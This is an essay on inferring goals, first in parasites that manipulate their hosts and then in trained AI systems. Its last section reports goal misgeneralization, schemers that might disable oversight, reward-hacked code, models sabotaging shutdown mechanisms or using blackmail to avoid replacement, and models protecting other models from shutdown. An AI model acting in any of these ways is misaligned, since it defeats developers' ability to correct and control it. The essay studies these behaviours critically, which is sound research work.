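Suppose a mosquito feeds every four days and each meal carries a 20% risk of death. If its immune reaction makes it skip the meals on days 4 and 8, it is certain to be alive for the meal on day 12 (ignoring other causes of death), whereas without the reaction its chance would be 64%. A parasite that is infective by day 12 can be transmitted at that meal. One that takes until day 14 must wait for the meal on day 16, and the mosquito has an 80% chance of living that long because it must first survive the meal on day 12. Selection would therefore favour the faster parasite, even though neither parasite sends the mosquito any signal.

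The numbers are invented, but missed meals can make a large difference to a mosquito's survival. Cator and colleagues injected mosquitoes with dead bacteria, then offered some blood every four days and withheld the second and third meals from others. About twice as many of those that missed meals were alive by the time malaria parasites would have matured. The researchers suggest that selection may have adjusted the parasite's development time to fit the mosquito's feeding pattern.

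If that is right, the good timing is partly an adaptation in the parasite's growth, not in the mosquito's behaviour. The original response could also have been a by-product that later parasites evolved to prolong or strengthen, because strains that did so left more offspring. Starks considers this a likely route to active manipulation. A host's behaviour could then be partly its own response and partly the parasite's doing, with no single answer to which of them "really" controls it.

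### Experiments that separate the explanations

Starks suggests putting implants in different parts of the wasp's abdomen to test what sets off its response. If wasps desert wherever the implant goes, a general reaction to injury is the simplest explanation. If they desert only when it is where a female *Xenos* would stick out, something about that position matters. Comparing an implant with a simple puncture would show whether a wound alone is enough. Any of these results could be explained without a signal from the parasite.

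Researchers could test for a signal by giving wasps extracts or secretions from *Xenos* without an implant. Desertion would support active manipulation if harmless extracts from another insect did not have the same effect. Without that control, the wasps might be reacting to foreign material, as the mosquitoes reacted to dead bacteria.

Starks's most ambitious proposal is to compare gene activity in the brains of infected wasps, implanted wasps, controls and healthy females that leave the nest naturally. If infected wasps closely resemble the healthy leavers, the parasite has probably triggered an existing programme, though the resemblance alone would not show whether it used a specific signal. If implanted wasps also resemble them, no specific signal is needed to trigger the programme. Changes that appear only in infected wasps would be better evidence for active manipulation, although damage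 from the living parasite might cause some of them.

Starks also suggests comparing wasps with different numbers of parasites. If the manipulation is passive, the response should appear once infection passes some threshold and then change little, whereas some forms of active manipulation should produce a steady increase. Starks concedes that neither prediction is certain, and the mosquito experiments make the test look unreliable. In those experiments, larger doses of dead bacteria produced larger changes in behaviour with no parasite present, so a steady increase can also come from the host's own response.

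For malaria, the most useful experiment would separate the age of the infection from the maturity of the parasite. Researchers could infect mosquitoes with fast- and slow-developing strains that provoke equally strong immune reactions. If the mosquitoes follow their own schedule, both groups should start seeking people again on the same day. If the parasites control the change, mosquitoes with the slower strain should start later.

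### When the goal and the mechanism predict different things

In ordinary conditions, the choice of description often makes no difference. Where there are no roads, "the worm wants permanent water" and "the mantid follows strongly polarised light" give nearly the same predictions of where infected mantids go. The goal description is easier to use, and it also explains why selection would have favoured polarisation over brightness as the cue.

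The predictions differ when the cue and the benefit don't occur together, which can happen naturally. A permanent pool with a pale bottom, for example, might polarise light only weakly. The goal predicts that infected mantids will enter it, while the cue predicts that most will pass it by. Researchers could test this by looking for hairworms in pale and dark pools that last all year.

The two explanations also make different predictions when a parasite is present but does not provoke the host's usual response. Suppose researchers prevented the early immune reaction in mosquitoes while letting malaria parasites develop normally. The parasites would still benefit if the mosquitoes avoided feeding for the first week, so the goal-based explanation predicts that the mosquitoes would avoid it. If the change in feeding is the mosquito's own response to infection, the mosquitoes should feed as usual.

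## What the pooled studies show, and what distorts them

The experiments described so far cover only a few parasites, several of them famous for doing something striking. A *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines the results of many studies, can test whether the same predictions hold more widely. Hafer-Hahmann's *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, published in February 2026, covers parasitic worms that need a predator to eat their host. It combines 1,635 comparisons between infected and uninfected hosts from 207 studies.

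### Putting different experiments on one scale

One study may record how high a gammarid swims, and another how soon a fish feeds after a scare. To combine them, Hafer-Hahmann converted each result to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. Suppose uninfected gammarids swim 10 centimetres above the bottom on average, infected ones swim at 13.6, and the standard deviation is 5 in both groups. Then *d* is 3.6 divided by 5, or 0.72. If the heights follow bell curves, a random infected gammarid will be higher than a random uninfected one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if *d* were zero.

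Hafer-Hahmann made *d* positive when the change should make the host easier to catch, and negative when it should make the host harder to catch. Each pooled average has a 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true average if the statistical model is right. When the interval includes zero, we can't be confident that there is any effect on average.

These averages can't separate host manipulation from by-products of infection. Biologists disagree about which changes count as manipulation, so Hafer-Hahmann included any change in behaviour or appearance that could plausibly affect the host's risk of being eaten, even if a gammarid is slow only because it is ill.

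### A scorecard

The table sets the main predictions from a parasite's supposed goal beside Hafer-Hahmann's results.

| Prediction | Pooled *d* (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Infective parasites make their hosts easier prey | 0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) | Supported |
| Parasites that are not yet infective make their hosts harder to catch | 0.08 (−0.32 to 0.44) | Not supported on average |
| When a host has both, the younger parasite keeps it safe, because it has more to lose | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.12) | Contradicted |
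| The effect is stronger with the next host than with a dead-end predator | 0.63 (0.25 to 0.99) against 0.47 (0.04 to 0.87) | Weakly supported |
| The effect is stronger where models say the parasite gains more from it | No clear effect of any of 11 factors | Not supported, but hard to test with these data |

The first result, which rests on 1,177 comparisons from 196 studies, is the least surprising, because a larger worm should make its host sicker anyway. The clear difference between infective and earlier stages shows that infections don't all have the same effect, but the effect could still grow with the worm. When Hafer-Hahmann compared types of behaviour, the largest effects were in the category that includes physical impairment, as we would expect from illness, although the differences between the types were too uncertain to rely on.

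The result for mixed infections comes from only 11 studies. It agrees with the copepod experiments, in which an older tapeworm prevailed over a younger one.

The evidence on specificity is weaker than the two averages suggest. The 0.63 combines tests in which the next host was present with tests that used a general sign of danger, which could stand for any predator. We can't learn from the second kind of test which predator benefits. The 0.47 comes from just 79 comparisons, but its interval excludes zero, so infected hosts seem more exposed than uninfected ones even to predators that kill the parasite.

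With no predator present, the average was 0.29 (−0.08 to 0.66), clearly lower than with the next host present. Hafer-Hahmann suggests that parasites might avoid some of the drawbacks of manipulation by changing the host mainly when a predator is near. But hosts with parasites that were not yet infective showed the same pattern, and those parasites would die if a predator ate the host. A simpler explanation is that healthy animals hide when they sense a predator, so infected animals that fail to hide differ more from healthy ones when a predator is near.

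### Protection before the parasite is infective

The average of 0.08 for protection early in an infection is the most damaging result for goal attribution, because early protection was the more surprising half of the prediction about timing. The average comes from 278 comparisons in 49 studies, most of which recorded behaviour that should affect predation without checking whether predators ate the host.

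Only 74 comparisons in the whole data set measured predation directly. In these, the average effect was 1.04 (0.31 to 1.82) for infective parasites and −0.13 (−0.82 to 0.59) for earlier stages, the latter based on eight comparisons from six papers. The average for earlier stages leans towards protection, but its interval runs from strong protection to considerable extra danger.

Hafer-Hahmann argues that behaviour may often be a reliable substitute for measured predation, because the two gave averages in a similar range. That is encouraging, but the averages can agree even if behaviour doesn't explain predation in a given host. In gammarids infected with *Pomphorhynchus*, for example, the two traits that seemed responsible did not explain the extra deaths.

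An average near zero can also result from real effects in opposite directions cancelling out. The pairing of host and parasite accounted for 19% of the variation in results for earlier stages, compared with 1.5% for infective stages. Some young parasites may therefore protect their hosts while others expose them, much as the same tapeworm protects a copepod but not a stickleback. If so, the goal correctly predicts early protection in some hosts, but we can't use it to work out which ones.

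An earlier meta-analysis was more favourable to the prediction. Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Magnitude and direction of parasite‐induced phenotypic alterations*, combined 279 estimates from 81 studies of 13 species of acanthocephalan. Larvae that were not yet infective tended to change their hosts' traits in the opposite direction to infective larvae, and by a similar amount. The researchers advise caution because they had few estimates for the younger larvae.

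Both analyses could be right if early protection is common in acanthocephalans and rare in other worms. The analyses are not independent, though, because Hafer-Hahmann's data include those that Fayard and colleagues collected. The early acanthocephalan estimates may also be too high, since a few striking results can easily distort a small set.

The pooled average is harder to interpret as a test of the goal because its signs depend on a judgement about what helps the parasite. A change counted as positive if it should favour the parasite's transmission, and some of the largest changes were in reproduction and immunity. Fayard and colleagues suggest that the parasite benefits when its host saves energy, which may be true, but weaker immunity might harm the parasite. Researchers need to know what the parasite gains from such a change to decide whether it counts for or against manipulation,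 and they can't learn that from the pooled average.

### Conditions that should matter

If selection shaped these effects, their strength should depend on what the parasite gains. For example, models predict the most enhancement where the right predator is scarce and the most early suppression where predators are common. Hafer-Hahmann found no clear effect for any of the 11 factors tested, including the host's size, lifespan and position in the food chain, the type of next host, and the size of the adult parasite.

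This is a weak test of the models. A host's body size is a crude substitute for its local death rate from each kind of predator, and two populations of the same species may face very different predators. Hafer-Hahmann makes a similar point and describes one study that compared local populations directly and found a tendency for acanthocephalans to change gammarids less where there were more fish, as the models would predict.

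The effects may depend somewhat on the next host. Worms that mature in birds seemed to have the strongest effects, and those that mature in land vertebrates, mostly mammals, the weakest. But the evidence for this difference disappeared when Hafer-Hahmann removed extreme results. Biologists have also studied the parasites of waterbirds unusually closely.

How closely the worms were related also explained very little of the variation in their effects, at most about 3%. Hafer-Hahmann takes this as a sign that manipulation has evolved many times, which was one of Poulin's criteria for an adaptation. The result is consistent with that, but relatedness, study and host together left 84% of the variation in the full data set unexplained. Similarities between related worms would be hard to detect among results that vary so much for unknown reasons.

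If a parasite acts as though it had this goal, we might also expect infected hosts to behave more alike than uninfected ones. If one place or level of activity suits the parasite best, selection should have brought infected hosts closer to it. Hasik and colleagues tested this by comparing how much hosts varied relative to their average. Parasites that need a predator to eat their host had no significant effect on this variation, but they made predation worse for the host by 0.80 standard deviations (0.05 to 1.56).

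The lack of an effect on variation is only weak evidence against manipulation. Infected hosts may carry one worm or 20, and the worms may differ in age, which would make the hosts vary more even if every worm had the same kind of effect. Comparing hosts that each carry one parasite of the same age would be more informative.

### Small studies with large effects

All of these averages depend on which results were published. *Publication bias* arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish results that show the expected effect, and it distorts small studies most. With ten infected and ten uninfected hosts, a difference usually has to reach a *d* of about 0.9 to be statistically significant, whereas with 100 in each group about 0.28 is enough. If the true effect is 0.3 and only significant results are published, the small studies will greatly exaggerate it.

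Hafer-Hahmann looked for this by comparing each result with its standard error, which measures imprecision and is larger for smaller studies. In the full data set, *d* rose by about 1.45 for each unit of standard error. At that rate, the effect in a study with ten hosts per group would be about 0.45 larger than in one with 100 per group.

Less precise studies reported more enhancement for infective parasites and more suppression for earlier stages. Chance alone should scatter these studies on both sides of the average, so their lean towards the predicted result at both stages is a sign of bias. The sign is weaker for earlier stages, because it was unclear whether accounting for precision improved the statistical model for them.

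Other things can produce the same pattern. Researchers who expect a large effect may reasonably plan a small study. Part of the slope may come from the formula for the standard error, which includes *d* itself. With ten hosts in each group, the standard error is about 0.45 when *d* is 0 and 0.55 when *d* is 2, so large effects look less precise even without bias. The formula can't easily explain the pattern for earlier stages, because their average effect is close to zero and large effects in either direction increase the standard error equally.

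Hafer-Hahmann kept the standard error in every model to allow for bias. How much this corrects an average depends on the size of the studies it describes. If 0.72 describes studies with 20 hosts in each group, the slope for the full data set implies only about 0.26 for a study large enough to make chance unimportant. This extrapolation is rough, and it corrects too much if some of the slope comes from the formula. For earlier stages, the correction would make suppression look even less likely, because the bias is towards suppression.

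Hasik and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the 154 studies they pooled. Those studies covered many kinds of parasite and many outcomes, including competition and plant-eating, where researchers often had no single result to hope for. A preference for expected results among studies of manipulation could therefore go undetected in the full set.

Bias can also show up as a change over time. In *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, Poulin (2000) found that the reported effects had shrunk. If the published evidence were representative, later studies should find effects about as large as earlier ones. One of the data sets held 114 comparisons from 21 studies published before 1993. Poulin observed that a new idea often prompts enthusiasm and a rush of studies, and advised readers to judge a result by its place in a "paradigm cycle".

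In Hafer-Hahmann's much larger data set, the effects of infective parasites showed no such decline, so they may have stabilised after the early enthusiasm. Results for earlier stages shifted towards suppression by about 0.03 a year, although it was again unclear whether including this trend improved the statistical model. The model that biologists usually cite for early suppression dates from 2009, so studies of suppression may still be in the enthusiastic part of the cycle. If so, we should expect their effects to shrink too.

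### Which parasites get studied

Besides publication bias, researchers' choice of parasites can distort the average. In the 2015 article *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, Poulin and Maure reviewed research on worms that need a predator to eat their host. Of 126 studies published from 2005 onwards, 34% concerned two genera of parasite, *Polymorphus* and *Pomphorhynchus*, and 39% used one genus of host, *Gammarus*.

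Researchers have good reasons to return to the same animals. They know how to keep them, and establishing a new species in the laboratory takes years and may not lead to a publishable result. But the species they chose to establish probably did something noticeable to begin with. Hafer-Hahmann likewise suspects that unstudied parasites have weaker effects on average.

Suppose the true effects of 100 parasites follow a bell curve with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If researchers study only the 20 with the strongest effects, the average will be about 0.76. Even if every study were large, honestly reported and published, the pooled average would be nearly four times too high for parasites in general. Comparing effects with standard errors would not reveal the problem, because each study would accurately estimate the effect of its own parasite.

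Poulin and Maure also found that many studies left out the most important test, which is whether predators eat more of the infected hosts. Researchers had studied 138 combinations of host and parasite but had run this test on only 26. For most parasites said to manipulate their hosts, researchers had "tacitly assumed" that the parasite benefited.

Researchers had also become less likely to infect hosts experimentally, doing so in about half of the studies in the 1990s but fewer than 10% in the early 2010s. Collecting animals that are already infected, the alternative, leaves open whether the unusual behaviour came before the infection.

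Unusual animals may be more likely to become infected, which could account for part of the pooled effect. In Hafer-Hahmann's analysis, infective parasites had an average effect of 0.85 (0.58 to 1.11) in naturally infected hosts and 0.47 (0.20 to 0.74) in hosts that researchers had infected. If this bias explained the whole difference, 0.47 would be the better estimate of the parasites' effect. But the difference could also arise because wild hosts carry more worms, or worms better matched to them. Hasik and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of study in their broader set, and even in Hafer-Hahmann's data the evidence that the method of infection mattered was uncertain.

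### Zombies and puppeteers

Some biologists suspect that the language used about parasites has added to these distortions. In *When fiction becomes fact*, Doherty (2020) argues that science fiction metaphors and words that give parasites human traits have become steadily more common over two decades, both in scientific papers and in the press. Doherty thinks repeating such language could hamper biologists' understanding of how complex and widespread manipulation is, and concludes from several widely reported parasites that some of the fiction is now accepted as fact.

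Such words are common in research papers. "Zombie" appears in the titles of studies of ants infected with the lancet fluke, fungus-infected ants in Thailand, infected flies that die at sunset and infected caterpillars that climb towards light. Starks warns against reading too much into the behaviour of infected wasps, but calls the word "almost irresistible".

Doherty's evidence from the press can't show how common words like "zombie" and "hijack" are there, because Doherty searched for headlines using those words. According to the data files for *When fiction becomes fact*, Doherty searched Google for "parasite" together with "manipulation", "mind", "hijack" or "zombie", and made a word cloud from the headlines. For the scientific literature, Doherty searched a database for papers that used particular words and grouped them by year. This method is better, but the number of papers on manipulation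 was growing anyway, so we would need to know what share of them used the words.

The claim that fiction passes for fact has better support. Poulin and Maure complain that researchers assume benefits they haven't tested, yet their article opens under the heading "Parasites as Puppeteers" and lists the alteration of human personality by *Toxoplasma* among the things biologists have learned. Hafer-Hahmann's introduction describes mice drawn to cat urine and a parasite that thereby ensures its passage to cats. But Boillat and colleagues found that their infected mice had no particular attraction to bobcat urine, and Tong and colleagues say nobody knows whether cats eat infected rodents more often than uninfected ones. Even researchers who are careful about bias can repeat the familiar story when introducing a subject.

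Nobody has shown that the words also inflated the measured effects, and the dates count against it. The shrinking effects Poulin reported all came from studies published before 2000, and the words spread mostly after that, so they are unlikely to have caused the early exaggeration. If they had inflated later results, the effects of infective parasites might have grown as the words became more common, but Hafer-Hahmann found no such trend. The apparent bias towards early suppression is even harder to blame on "zombie", since the word suggests a host rushing to its death, not one hiding from predators.

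Researchers who use the word "zombie" do not always report what it suggests. Elya and colleagues, for example, put it in the title of the paper in which they showed that dying flies do not always climb.

Dramatic language and large published effects could easily have a common cause, because a parasite with a striking effect attracts both headlines and researchers who want a reliable effect to study. Weak evidence may also encourage storytelling. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argue that most research on mechanisms fails to connect the parasite with the changes reported in its host, so researchers can't tell manipulation from the side effects of disease and rely on narratives to explain their results.

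Researchers could test the effect of wording by sending reviewers the same manuscript in two versions, one about a "zombie" host and one about an infected host with altered behaviour. Half of the reviewers in each group would receive a version in which the parasite had no effect. If the dramatic wording made reviewers more willing to accept the positive result, or less willing to accept the negative one, it would be contributing to publication bias. If it made no difference, the wording could still mislead readers, but it would not explain the missing studies.

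## Predicting trained AI systems from attributed goals

Biologists infer what a parasite "wants" from what selection has kept, and people who work on artificial intelligence often infer what a trained system wants in a similar way. A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand. In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. After many rounds, the network mostly does what scored well, so people naturally say that it wants whatever earned the reward.

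Unlike parasitologists, developers know exactly what was rewarded, because they chose the reward. But training, like natural selection, acts only on what the system does. If two aims would have produced the same actions in training, the reward can't favour one over the other. The developers may not find out which aim describes the system until its surroundings change.

### An agent that ran past the coin

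The standard example is a small network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained to play the video game CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else scored. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied so much in other ways that the network could not succeed by memorising a route.

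The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a *proxy*, something that accompanied the reward in training, instead of the intended goal. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" had predicted the same behaviour in every training level, much as the descriptions of the mantids had made the same predictions until the mantids encountered asphalt.

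Another possible description was that the agent wanted to reach the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so "it wants to go right" was the better description.

However, the goal of reaching the wall better fitted another part of the same system, called the critic. During training, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to adjust the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Even this small program therefore fails Okasha's condition for attributing a goal to an organism, which is that its parts serve one overall end.

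Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler to recognise than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent scored by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Someone who knew that keys had been scarce in training might have guessed this.

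A third game had no such clue. The agent learned to go to a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, seeking yellow objects would have earned the same reward as seeking lines, so nobody could have predicted the choice from the reward alone.

A small change in training can alter which goal fits a CoinRun agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often if 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the original result and also reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would collect them anywhere in the level.

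*CoinRun* (2023) shows why a raw success rate can be misleading evidence that an agent wants something. A standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the levels, but a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.5%, simply by running into it. An agent with improved training reached 65.4%. Its lead over the random program was nearly three times the standard agent's, but still only about ten percentage points. The random program serves as a control, as a host that is merely sick does in a study of parasitic manipulation.

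### Putting a number on a goal attribution

Dennett held that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned that standard into a calculation. The observer states the goal as a *utility function*, which gives a value to every possible outcome, then works out how a system with that goal would behave at each level of competence, from random to perfect, while assuming as little else as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting level predicts the system's actions than guessing does.

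Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, equally often. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting version of "it wants the cheese" gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese and 0.2 to a move away. To score it, we average the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

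Guessing gives every move a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves can be predicted just as well from where the cheese is.

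We can do the same for a simplified CoinRun in which the agent chooses once between left and right. In training, the coin is always on the right and the agent always goes right, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" both score 0.69. If we then put the coin on each side equally often and the agent still always goes right, the score for "it wants the coin" falls to zero and the score for "it wants to go right" stays at 0.69.

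If we put the coin on the left only one time in ten, the goal "coin" still scores 0.37. An observer who didn't think to test the goal "right" would conclude that the agent pursues coins, but not very reliably.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on agents in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side. As they enlarged the target area, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, even though the agents still played perfectly. More ways of behaving now led to the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence of a goal. When the researchers searched for other goals, they found that the agents' movements fitted a narrower one, reaching the nearest squares of the target. Similarly, a fungus-infected ant found biting a leaf vein is better evidence of a goal than one found lying on the ground, because fewer ways of behaving lead to that outcome.

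Langosco and colleagues used a related calculation to estimate whether a program moving through a grid was pursuing some square or following fixed rules. The probability that the program was pursuing a goal was 99.99% for one that headed for the wrong square, and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The method distinguishes a program with the wrong goal from one that lacks skill, but the observer has to list the possible goals beforehand.

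MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that acts predictably gets the highest score for "wanting" to perform exactly the actions it performs. Scoring a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on the text it produces would therefore reveal little about its goals. The observer would have to choose an outcome beyond the text itself, such as whether a program keeps running, and would need a way to test other behaviors in the same surroundings.

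The score also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts well when conditions change, but they leave that idea to later work. They did not test language models, and the shutdown experiments of 2025 and 2026 counted how often models complied under different instructions but did not calculate such a score.

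### Predicting from reward, selection or character

A language model is trained in two stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to give the replies they want, partly by rewarding good ones. Researchers disagree about which stage better predicts its behaviour.

The simplest prediction is that the model will pursue whatever post-training rewarded. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more careful version, the *behavioural selection model*. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that an observer considers the "cognitive patterns" that might drive the network's actions and asks which of them would produce behaviour during training that causes training to keep them. This closely resembles asking which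 fluke strains would have left the most offspring.

A model that scores well in training might be one of several kinds. A *fitness-seeker* aims at being kept by training, or at something close to that, such as reward. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal, and does what training favours so that it will be kept and have the power to pursue that goal later. A *kludge* is a set of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user. If one way of acting scores best in training, all three will act that way. They will differ once the model is in use, when a schemer might disable the systems that oversee it and a kludge would probably carry on with its habits.

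So the behavioural selection model gives one definite prediction only after someone decides which pattern training is likely to produce. The follow-up post also says that the model leaves out how an AI system might change its own aims by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a network that learns to predict stories, speeches and arguments during pre-training also learns to imitate the people in them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of training a model to give a certain reply, they ask what sort of character would give it, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

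They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to this character, the Assistant, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network. Dennett similarly attributed the goal of the infected ant's climb to the fluke rather than the ant. However, biologists can find the fluke under a microscope, while the boundary between the Assistant and the network is part of the theory.

Suppose training has rewarded a model for cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The table shows what we would expect under each description.

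| Description of the model | If a new kind of cheating would score better | Where nobody is scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| It wants reward | It uses the new method | No clear prediction |
| It is a schemer | It uses the new method if that helps it to be kept | It tries to gain or keep influence |
| It is a kludge | It misses the new method unless it resembles the old one | It repeats old habits where they fit |
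| It plays a character who cheats | It uses the new method if such a character would | It is dishonest in unrelated ways too |

The best-tested prediction is the last one, that training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, though no training example had rewarded this. A person who secretly puts weaknesses into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the character model leads us to expect this change, while knowing only that training rewarded insecure code would give us no reason to expect it.

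In a further experiment, researchers kept the insecure code the same but rewrote the requests to ask for it explicitly. The resulting models did not become generally malicious. Writing insecure code on request is compatible with being helpful, so the code no longer implied a malicious author, and the result also fits the character model. An observer who looked only at which replies the training favoured would have predicted the same result in both experiments, because the replies were the same.

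Both results came out before the 2026 article that cites them as support, so neither shows that anyone used this version of the model to predict something new. But the general idea dates from at least 2022, and the experiment with rewritten requests could easily have contradicted it. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training documents made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. If the post-training was the same in each case, reward could not explain the difference.

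Other behaviour fits the character model less well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one of Anthropic's contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Certain meaningless strings of characters can also make models answer requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to simulate the character, as when an author gets a fact wrong and the character repeats it. This is plausible, but almost any result that doesn't fit the character model could be explained the same way. A fairer test would require them to say beforehand which errors a limited network should make.

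They are unsure whether the Assistant character explains everything. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the user's half of a conversation and let it continue the user's text. The user was about to toss a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a harmful request. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The same network before post-training usually favoured neither side. Since the model was writing as the user, the Assistant's preferences had either spread to other characters or affected the network more generally.

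They also show how a system could deceive people without containing a deceptive character. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice and lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, and an observer who understood both perfectly would still not know when the network would switch. The same uncertainty makes it hard to predict what a chatbot will do after a long conversation has drawn it away from its usual character, as with the personas that some people say spread between users.

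### Why some models resist being shut down

Some language models have been described as trying to avoid being shut down, a disputed attribution that has been tested more thoroughly than most. Researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models simple tasks in a simulated computer environment and told them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with the mechanism, some models did so in up to 97% of trials.

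Schlatter and colleagues say that these models acted to complete the task rather than to survive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a team at Google DeepMind proposed that the behaviour came from ambiguity about which of two instructions took priority, since obeying the shutdown meant leaving the assigned maths problems unfinished.

These explanations predict different behavior. If the model's goal is to survive, it should resist shutdown even after it has finished its work, and resist more if shutdown means permanent deletion. If its goal is to finish the work, it should stop resisting once the work is done. If it resists because its priorities are unclear, it should comply as soon as someone clarifies them.

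The DeepMind team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment and counted it as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of 1,000 trials. When they added that this instruction took precedence over all others, it complied every time. It still complied every time when they said it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and when the shutdown order came after it had finished the maths. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under these three conditions, with 500 trials each.

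With no resistance in 1,000 trials, the true rate of resistance in that exact setting is probably below about 0.3%. That is strong evidence against a robust drive to survive in these models, at least in that environment, but weaker evidence that unclear priorities were the whole explanation, because the team changed two things at once. Besides clarifying priorities, the new instructions told the model to keep requesting the next task, because it had sometimes stopped altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the original 16% may therefore have been attempts to obey.

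The models may also not have believed that they were in danger. In the trials with an advance warning, 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply included written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If a system takes a threat for part of a game, its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if it took the threat seriously.

Unclear priorities explain Palisade's results less neatly. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which did not eliminate resistance in every model, though the DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. The Palisade researchers were also surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers set general rules, than when it was in the user's message. None of the three explanations predicts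 this difference, just as the fungus's supposed goal could not predict how infected flies would respond to red light.

People who commented on the DeepMind post objected that wanting to finish the task is worrying enough. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model need not value survival in itself to resist shutdown. This is called *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters, because if a model takes its goal from its instructions, developers can also use the instructions to limit how it pursues that goal. A critic answered that if a model works out in every conversation that staying on is useful, it is about as dangerous as a model that always wants to stay on.

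Both sides expect a model with an unfinished task to resist in some circumstances, so the experiment can't settle that argument. They disagree about whether written instructions will keep overriding such reasoning as models become more capable. The DeepMind tests used models from 2025, and newer ones could differ in either direction.

Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic experiment that removed the conflict between goals. The researchers gave models no particular goal and told them their replacement would share their aims, yet most still resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. This is better evidence for something like self-preservation, because no task was at stake. Anthropic's researchers thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

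Explanations of similar behaviour towards other models vary even more. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found models acting to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human protectiveness from their training text, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be showing "something resembling AI solidarity". The behaviour was more common when models had information about other models in the scenario, but this hardly helps to choose between the explanations, since all three require that information. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the behaviour, so testing them would take a new case.

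### What mental language assumes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) think much of this work repeats an old mistake. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new ideas.

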